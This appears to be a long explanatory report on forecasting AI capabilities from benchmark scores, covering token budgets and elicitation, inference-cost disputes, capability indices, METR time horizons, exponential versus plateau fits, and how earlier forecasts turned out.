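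Feedback made a large difference on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it. A programmer can often supply this feedback by running tests, but someone who asks a question because they do not know the answer cannot.

Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because an attempt earned credit if any of its answers was correct, whereas a real user would have to pick out the correct one. When the team counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The measured gains are therefore a better estimate of what customers would get on software tasks than on medical or academic questions.

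The experiment was also limited to one scaffold, and a more elaborate one might have used the extra tokens better. The FrontierMath result comes from twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to fewer than one and a half problems. Those problems are public, and the newer models' training data may include them.

### What newer models do better at the same budget

McFadyen and colleagues also asked how newer models improve when the budget stays the same. They divided the improvement into three parts, using the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks:

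- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. It rose on all six benchmarks. From the oldest model to the newest, the fitted chance of solving a task of average difficulty rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro.
- **Reliability** is how often a model succeeds at the tasks within its reach. It rose on every benchmark except HealthBench.
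- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve those tasks. It improved on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

The efficiency gains were sometimes large. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model's fitted token use was about a quarter of the oldest model's. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens, so the team repeated the comparison on the 27 tasks that every model had solved. On those tasks, the newest model needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

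Better efficiency means that a newer model needs fewer tokens for tasks older models could already do. Greater reach has a different implication for forecasts, because it means that the newer model succeeds where the older one failed even with the same large token budget. But AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

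Newer models' scores also tended to rise more steeply as the token budget grew on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks. On the other three benchmarks, a model's age had little to do with how steeply its score rose.

### Cyber time horizons at two budgets

This difference in steepness can change the estimated speed of progress. In July 2026, AISI compared time horizons at an 80% success rate on its capture-the-flag tasks, using token budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million. With the larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

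A token limit affects the longest tasks most. Across 78 of these hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose with the time a skilled human would take, though with a lot of variation. A limit of 2.5 million tokens may be more than enough for a ten-minute task but too low to test a model fairly on a ten-hour one. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

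Newer models are more likely to work on tasks long enough for the token limit to matter, so a small budget understates their ability more than it does that of older models. Across the past year's models, AISI found that the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40–50 days with the larger budget and 67–91 days with the smaller one. At these rates, the horizon would grow roughly 160- to 560-fold in a year with the larger budget and 16- to 44-fold with the smaller. One year of models is too little evidence for either projection, but the choice of budget alone changes the result about tenfold.

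AISI explained in May 2026 that it used its low limit because, without it, models succeeded so often that their time horizons became impossible to calculate. The limit kept the results measurable and comparable, but they understated what the models could do. A larger budget therefore helps only if the benchmark also contains tasks hard enough to need it.

### Separating better models from higher spending

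Testing every model with the same small compute budget can make progress look too slow. Raising the budget every year makes progress look too fast, because the trend then includes gains from the extra compute as well as from better models.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 30 to 60 in a year, while evaluators increase the budget tenfold. If the new model scores 50 at the old budget, then 20 of the 30 points come from the better model and 10 from the extra spending. Suppose someone also tests the old model at the larger budget and gets 34:

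| | Old budget | Ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 34 |
| New model | 50 | 60 |

The new model scores 20 points higher than the old one at the old budget and 26 points higher at the larger budget. The gap widens because the new model makes more use of the extra tokens. The published trend shows a 30-point gain because it also includes the effect of raising the budget. A forecaster who expects another 30 points next year is assuming another tenfold rise in spending. If the budget will stay at its new level, the 26-point gain is the better guide. A forecast of 20 points, based on the old budget, is probably too low.

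This calculation requires running both models at both budgets, which evaluators rarely do. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set-up allowed 100,000 tokens per problem in mid-2025 and one million by November. McFadyen and colleagues found that a further tenfold increase, to ten million, raised scores by about 12 points on their small sample. A FrontierMath trend line that spans the 2025 change therefore probably includes some gains from the higher token limit as well as from better models.

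In hacking, larger token budgets and newer models both raise scores substantially. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and each generation of models beat the previous one at the same budget.

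Matching token budgets only partly solves the problem, because one model's tokens can cost several times as much as another's. To predict what capabilities people will be able to afford, a forecaster needs to know how the score changes with the money spent.

### The dispute over cost

Training costs can be spread over millions of users, but every task a model does adds its own inference cost. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), argues that part of METR's time-horizon trend comes from unsustainable growth in inference spending. METR aims to measure the best performance a model can reach whatever the cost, so its trend could continue even if running models on these tasks became too expensive for ordinary use.

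Ord estimated an "hourly" cost for each model by dividing the cost of attempting a task at a given time horizon by the hours a human would need. On a METR chart, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. An attempt at the longer task therefore cost about $240, roughly 25 times as much as the shorter one, though a human would need less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. These figures are for a 50% success rate, so a buyer would on average pay for two attempts per success.

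Across the models on the chart, longer horizons correlated with higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence. He acknowledges that the prices of OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high, that the sample was small, and that he did not plot hourly cost against release date. However, he found the same correlation on a METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars.

Some growth in spending is harmless, because longer tasks also cost more when humans do them. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the concern is rising cost relative to human labour, and that this probably does not explain most recent progress. Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, so the disagreement here is about the facts. Cyber tasks support Redwood's view. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80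 per attempt for The Last Ones. Twenty hours of human work at Ord's rate of $120 an hour would cost $2,400, which would pay for about 30 attempts.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that a high price at launch does not last. His analysis includes only models that were state of the art when they came out, so it leaves out the cheaper models that later match them. In April 2025, for example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

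Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be less dependable on other tasks.

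Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, since Ord is writing about the newest abilities and Epoch AI about older ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found both trends in price data from several benchmarks. The price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in the list price per token for models of equal capability, as measured by a statistical score from many benchmarks. He estimated that this price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an uncertainty range from 10% to 59%, whereas a fivefold fall would be 80%. He found no fall between January and July 2026.

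Much of the conflict comes from what each study measured. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of reaching a given benchmark result, which falls if a model needs fewer tokens. Zhu's main index leaves out the number of tokens and covers models across the whole market, including many that a careful buyer would ignore. But even the lowest price for a sufficiently capable model in his data fell by only about 37% to 57% a year, depending on the capability required. Including overpriced models therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

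The price of a completed task would be the most useful figure, but Zhu could not establish whether it had fallen. He had token counts from only one date, in July or August 2026, and had to assume that they applied to earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest costs in a study by Emberson and Roodman, which estimated that costs fell thirteenfold each year.

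These rates imply very different delays between the first demonstration of an ability and its ordinary use. If a model can do a job but costs ten times too much, the wait is one year if prices fall tenfold annually, about 17 months if they fall fivefold, and about four and a half years at Zhu's 40% a year. The benchmark-based rates are probably the better guide for a buyer who can switch to the cheapest adequate model, but they may be too optimistic for work that small models do less dependably than their scores suggest. A shortage of computing capacity could also lengthen the wait. Epoch AI expects such a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models, though it thinks cheaper models will keep catching up quickly.

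## Methods for turning scores into forecasts

A forecaster who has comparable scores for past models still needs a rule for extending them. Each rule relates scores to something that should keep changing fairly predictably, usually the date or the amount of training compute. The simplest rules use one benchmark, while others combine many benchmarks or convert scores into human working time.

### An S-curve for one benchmark

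A straight line through rising scores will sooner or later pass 100%. Forecasters therefore use an S-shaped curve, usually the logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number *z* into one between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*a* × *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The forecaster finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the past scores, then reads the curve at a later date or a larger amount of compute. If *x* is in years and *a* is 1.5, a score of 18% becomes 50% after one year and 82% after two.

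In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), Epoch AI tested forecasts based on training compute, using 36 models from 11 architectures and two broad collections of language tasks. Raw compute is a poor guide when a model was trained on too little data for its size. Epoch AI therefore estimated how well each model predicted text, and then how much compute a training run with the ideal balance of model size and data would have needed to do as well. It fitted a curve relating these compute estimates to the weaker models' scores, then used it to predict the stronger models' scores. The average error was six percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew with larger increases. Single tasks were harder to predict than a whole collection. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, because ability at a single task can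 appear suddenly.

The curve is least useful near 0%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, solving one more task raises *ax* + *b* by 0.70 if the score was 1%, but by only 0.04 if it was 50%. If *a* is 1.5 per year, one lucky success shifts the forecast date by more than five months at 1% and by ten days at 50%. A score of exactly 0% is even less informative, because the model may be close to solving the tasks or years away. Epoch AI found that forecasts need some prior progress. In March 2026, when the best ARC-AGI-3 score was 0.50%, a curve fitted to the available scores could hardly have given a useful date for reaching 60%.

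Two models of very different ability can both score near 100%, so scores in that range stop tracking progress. Errors in the answer key may also keep the highest achievable score a few points below 100%, so a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will misread the last part of the curve. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem at the bottom, where guessing among four options gives an average of 25%.

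### One capability score from many benchmarks

Because models often saturate a benchmark within months, the useful middle of any one curve is short. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many short curves into a long one. They gave every model *m* a capability *C* and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, all on one scale:

expected score = σ(*α_b* × (*C_m* − *D_b*))

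A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability, is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty. The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. This method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

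The scale is arbitrary, because adding one to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version in different units, called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

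Although the formula contains no dates, the capability of the best models rose in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 3, and GPT-5 is the best model. If the trend continues, the best score should develop as follows:

| Years from now | Frontier capability | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 16% |
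| 1 | 3.20 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.75 | 84% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 96% |

The steady rise in capability produces a 34-point jump in each of the first two years and a 12-point jump in the third. But a forecaster can't determine the slope from today's 16% alone. With the difficulty adjusted to give 16% today, next year's score would be 37% if the slope were 2 and 63% if it were 4. Estimating the slope requires models that score in the middle of the range, and a new benchmark has few of them. Ho and colleagues suspect that this shortage causes their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

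A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained on average 81% of the variation between models. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to general performance, but a forecaster interested only in coding should check whether coding follows the general trend.

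*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) had earlier used principal component analysis to extract capability scores. This technique finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second combination that explains as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Across 77 models, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflected programming.

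To predict a harder benchmark, Ruan and colleagues put a weighted sum of a model's three components into an S-curve. They also related each component *S* to training compute *F*:

*S* = *θ* × log *F* + *ν*

The values of *θ* and *ν* differ between model families, which are groups of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Two families can therefore have the same relationship between capability and benchmark score even though one needs far more compute to reach a given capability. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The differences between families may explain why capability scores predicted the stronger models' results much better than raw compute did.

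They also used the results of much weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do on two agent benchmarks. This is encouraging because the inputs were simple tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, but they checked the predictions on only the top tenth of the models on each benchmark. The method also needs an almost complete table of scores, whereas the formula of Ho and colleagues works with a table that is four-fifths empty.

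### Forecasting in two steps

A capability score becomes a forecast once somebody predicts the score itself. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, do this in two steps:

1. capability = *c* × date + *d*
2. benchmark score = σ(*e* × capability + *f*)

The straight line is fitted only to frontier models, those more capable than any earlier model. The S-curve is fitted to all models, which assumes that strong and weak models follow the same relationship between capability and score.

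Substituting the first formula into the second gives σ(*ec* × date + *ed* + *f*), which is another S-curve against date, so the one-step method could also produce any curve that the two-step method produces. The two-step method's advantage is that it uses more data. A new benchmark may have only three or four frontier results, but results from many older models can help to fit the S-curve, and the line can use models that nobody has run on that benchmark.

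Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method predicted the score from either release date or training compute, directly or through one of two capability measures. The measures were the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The team divided the models by date into four groups and, for each group after the first, fitted each method to all earlier groups and predicted that group's scores. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.082 is about eight percentage points.

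| Starting from | Directly | Through Elo | Through principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

Forecasting from date through the principal component reduced the error by about a third compared with date alone. An extra step does not always help, since forecasting from compute through Elo was the worst method of all. Date also predicts individual models' scores poorly. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, not just the best, date gave the largest error, 0.146, because developers release both weak and strong models every month.

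The ranking is somewhat uncertain because there were few frontier models to test on, some test periods lasted only two months, and all six benchmarks came from one leaderboard. An error of eight points over a few months does not show how large the error would be over two years.

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo over the slightly more accurate principal component because almost every frontier model had a public Elo rating. Elo also has no upper limit, whereas a principal component stops rising once models saturate all the benchmarks in it. But an Elo rating only measures a model relative to the others on the site, so a forecast of 1,500 points for next year means how next year's model would rate against today's models.

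### Time horizons

Ho and colleagues project a capability score of 4.4 for October 2028, but that score means little to someone planning for that year. METR's time horizon instead expresses capability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

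METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the calculation. METR's staff time skilled people on each task and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or estimate the time if there are none. Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times. For each model, METR fits the curve

chance of success = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the chance is 50%. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Many of the tasks belong to families of similar ones, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

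The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours when *β* is 1 and about 1.2 hours when *β* is 0.6. A model with a 12-hour horizon may therefore be dependable only on much shorter tasks. The hours refer to human labour. As METR (2026) points out, a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently.

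METR plots the logarithm of frontier models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight trend line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

For a rough forecast, take GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR estimated its horizon at 214 minutes in a table from January 2026. After *n* days, the forecast is 214 × 2^(*n*/doubling time). METR's data give three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts:

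| Trend since | Doubling time | Forecast for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 25 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 61 hours |

A one-year forecast changes almost fivefold depending on the starting year. Uncertainty about GPT-5's horizon, which has a 95% range of 117 to 480 minutes, adds a factor of about two in either direction. A careful forecaster would start from the fitted line instead of one model, but would still have to choose which period to fit. METR's test set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not properly test the highest forecast.

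Ho and colleagues connected their capability scores to time horizons with the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

The relationship is close, with an *R*² of 0.85. If the capability score rises by 0.55 units a year, the formula predicts that horizons will grow 7.6-fold annually, doubling about every four months. The predicted horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The range is wide largely because the formula is exponential, so an error of only 0.1 in the capability score changes the horizon by about 45%.

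### Where better elicitation enters a forecast

A trend in scores by release date includes past gains from larger training runs, better scaffolds, higher token limits and new training methods. Extending it assumes that all of these will continue at their average past rate. The forecast will be too high if evaluators stop raising token limits, and too low if a new training method arrives. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the next year, probably because developers adopted reasoning models.

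A trend against training compute leaves most of these gains out. Ho and colleagues estimated how much that matters by writing capability as

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms, including everything else that lets a model do more with the same compute. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one method at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* then rose by about 0.30 a year, over half of the total rise of 0.55. On that estimate, a forecaster who counted only the growth in compute would miss more than half of the progress. The estimate is very rough, because the three families gave quite different values of *k*, and the annual rise in *b* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

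A capability score can also reflect the test set-up as well as the model. The scores that Ho and colleagues took from outside sources generally came from different scaffolds. If one developer reports results with an elaborate scaffold and another with a simple one, any gain from the elaborate scaffold raises the first model's capability score.

Forecasters can account for elicitation explicitly by fitting separate curves for low and high effort. Pimpale and colleagues tested 17 models with one simple scaffold for their low curve and added the best results from public leaderboards for the high one. For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low effort and 87% with high effort. The high curve reaches 90% around March 2026, almost two years before the low curve does in January 2028. The gap was much smaller on Cybench, a set of hacking problems (55% against 66%), probably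 because fewer people had tried to get high scores on it. The high curve is harder to interpret because almost every point on it comes from a different scaffold, and their developers kept improving them.

Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to results on a school maths benchmark using plain prompts, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a vote among five reasoned answers. In all three cases, they could predict stronger models' results from those of weaker models. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning grew markedly as models became more capable, while the additional benefit of voting grew less. Adding a fixed number of points for better elicitation would therefore have underestimated the benefit of reasoning prompts for stronger models.

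Another method is to add a term to the capability equation for enhancements such as better tools. Davidson and colleagues expressed enhancements as multiples of training compute, so an enhancement equivalent to *G* times the training compute adds *k* × ln *G* to a model's capability. With *k* at 0.168, a fivefold gain adds 0.27 units, about as much as the frontier gains in half a year. Forecasters can use this term to estimate an existing model's capability after its users have improved their tools, which they cannot do directly from a trend across new models. But the term should include only enhancements that the original test left out. Published scores already reflect the developer's fine-tuning and usually a scaffold, and counting those twice would make the forecast too high.

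METR's time horizons should be grouped with trends over time, because METR tests each model with the methods current at the time. In January 2026 it also replaced its in-house testing software with Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, each of the three models that METR tested with both systems had nearly the same horizon on both, so the switch probably had little effect on the trend.

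### How much the analysis affects a time horizon

A model near the limit of the test set has a less certain horizon, because few tasks are hard enough for it. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. To test the fitting method, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Under the logistic curve, failure at a trivial task is almost impossible, so a few such failures make the best-fitting curve much shallower. A shallower curve predicts more success on very long tasks and less on moderately long ones.

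METR tried several other changes:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing a mistaken penalty on steep curves | up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others |
| Correcting for errors in human times | perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

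METR has adopted the first of these changes. The last is so uncertain because human times vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the set are probably there partly because someone overestimated how long they take, which inflates the horizons of the most capable models.

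These errors may have little effect on forecast dates. If every estimate is 1.4 times the true horizon and horizons double every 89 to 131 days, the forecast date for reaching a given horizon is only about six to nine weeks too early. Overestimates that affect only the newest models distort forecasts more, because they make the trend too steep.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned whether each doubling of human time makes a task equally harder for AI. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a flexible curve, the same for every AI model, and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both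 are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on held-out data better than METR's formula did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but some of the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes may have required little improvement.

Others object that there are too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range where the best models scored during 2025. METR has since increased the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it has measured human times for only five of those 31. Another post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, argues that the error ranges are too wide to reveal short-term trends. It gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose range overlaps substantially with that of GPT-4, an obviously weaker model released 15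 months earlier.

An overlap between two models' ranges is weaker evidence that they perform equally well than it seems. METR's ranges reflect how much a horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks. When two models attempt the same tasks, the choice of tasks affects both in much the same way, so one can be clearly better even when their ranges overlap. The criticism is stronger for the slope over a few months, which depends on a handful of models. Even the second post accepts that the trend over several years is visible.

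### Exponential growth or a plateau

Early on, an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as they fit continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models and found that it had already passed its steepest point, on June 6, 2025. From then on, each year would add less than the year before.

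Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But this compares errors in the horizon itself, which their method minimised, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, the few recent models with long horizons dominate the result and a tenfold error on an early model barely affects the fit, whereas on a logarithmic scale a twofold error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested all the curves on the same data they had fitted them to.

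The simple S-curve's ceiling soon proved too low. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its steepest point, so METR's original estimates of 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 138 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) imply a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR's later estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is well above that, even after the largest correction in the table.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex formula that is harder to dismiss:

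horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning, and "base" and "reasoning" each follow their own S-curve over time. Because the two are multiplied, the total can keep growing quickly while one levels off, as long as the other is still rising. In the fitted version, growth in base ability starts to slow in November 2024 and growth in reasoning in June 2026. After that, only another advance of similar importance could keep growth exponential. On this view, anyone who extends METR's trend line is assuming that such advances will keep arriving, as they have so far.

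This formula and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026 and then diverge, but METR's measurements stop just before that. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and Nguyen and Fithian report that the chart ends with Claude Mythos in May. Ge and colleagues do not claim to have shown that progress will level off, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their stronger point is that a good fit to past horizons is not enough to choose between the two curves. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another re-analysis on LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion.

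### Gaps in the public record

Better data could settle some of these disputes, but much of it is not public. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the records for 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. Only seven, none from 2026, had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so forecasters have little data for relating the two. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, had no compute estimate. The seven systems may also be unrepresentative, because developers choose whether to disclose compute.

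Costa also checked whether successive versions of a benchmark use the same scale. For seven systems with horizons from both METR's original test set and its 2026 replacement, the logarithm of the new horizon rose 1.206 times as fast as the logarithm of the old one (95% range 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old set corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old set to 131 with the new. The difference in scale alone would shorten it to 137 days, so most of the apparent acceleration probably came from changing the test. Joining old and new results into one trend line without a correction will make part of this change look like faster progress.

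The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's current time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's audit. Those 52 results share tasks, human completion times and fitting methods, so an error in any of these could affect all of them. They are therefore much weaker evidence than 52 results from independent groups would be.

The audit's percentages do not describe the whole field, because Costa chose the 62 systems partly for the attempted analysis of compute and capability. The comparison of METR's two test sets also treats the old horizons as exact, although their error ranges are very wide. Forecasts based on release date, which did best in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, can still be made when a compute estimate is missing.

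Costa would require a forecast to state the exact benchmark version, scaffold and token budget, and how the forecaster linked old versions to new ones. Linking versions requires testing many models on both. Costa estimates that about 31 models would have to be tested on both of METR's test sets to reliably detect a 10% difference in slope between them. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new set, partly because developers had already withdrawn some of the others.

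## How forecasts from benchmark data have turned out

Several forecasters in 2025 and early 2026 named a benchmark, a number and a date, and most of those dates have now passed. Some underestimated progress and others overestimated it. Their forecasts are hard to score partly because the results have changed since the forecasters wrote.

### SWE-bench Verified in January 2026

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. The team's simple scaffold gave the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or two million tokens. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The top scaffolds typically used more computation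 on each problem, and often had prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate ones for locating the bug and for writing tests.

In mid-January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon of any model on METR's tasks. It had scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in Anthropic's own test and 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forecast for January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
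|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 33% | 54% | 76.8% |
| Best scaffold | 62.2% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Gap | 29 points | 33 points | 4 points |

The forecasts were therefore about 23 points too low for simple scaffolds and about six points too high for the best ones. If another team had beaten 80.9% with a more elaborate scaffold, the overestimate would be smaller and the final gap between simple and the best scaffolds somewhat wider.

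Any gap has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, but that explains only part of the change. The better scaffold raised the ratio of solved to unsolved problems 3.3-fold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic's set-up raised it only 1.3-fold with Opus 4.5. This fits the view that developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds used to do for them. It may also explain why one forecast was too high and the other too low. The high curve rose steeply partly because people kept improving their scaffolds, and those improvements helped less once models could do more without them. The low curve came from a single scaffold and mostly from models that did not reason at length, so it missed the gains from training models to reason and use tools. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that such training might make their forecasts too low.

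The comparison is less exact because Mini-SWE-agent is not the scaffold the team used in 2025, and part of the 23 points may come from looser limits on how long the model could work. The high curve also assumed that a perfect score was possible, which faulty problems in the benchmark may prevent. The team gave a wide 95% range, October 2025 to September 2027, for when the best scaffolds would reach 90%, and a score of 81% in January 2026 is consistent with that.

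### Extending METR's trend

The seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025 also implies a forecast for early 2026. METR estimates the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. If the frontier horizon had doubled every 207 days, it would have reached about 3.2 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out a little under a year later. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, nearly four times the forecast.

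Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has stressed how noisy the measurement is. Lee also points out that the estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, and that this apparent jump may be a statistical artefact. But the forecast of 3.2 hours is below even the bottom of the range. Growth from one hour to 12 in about a year means a doubling every 97 days, and the two ends of the range imply 144 and 57 days. Noise could explain the two-month jump, but it is a poor explanation for the whole year's growth.

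Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. The evidence for this came from only six models, so it was reasonable to prefer the longer record. Yet the faster rate would have given a forecast of 5 to 14 hours for February 2026, a range that includes METR's estimate.

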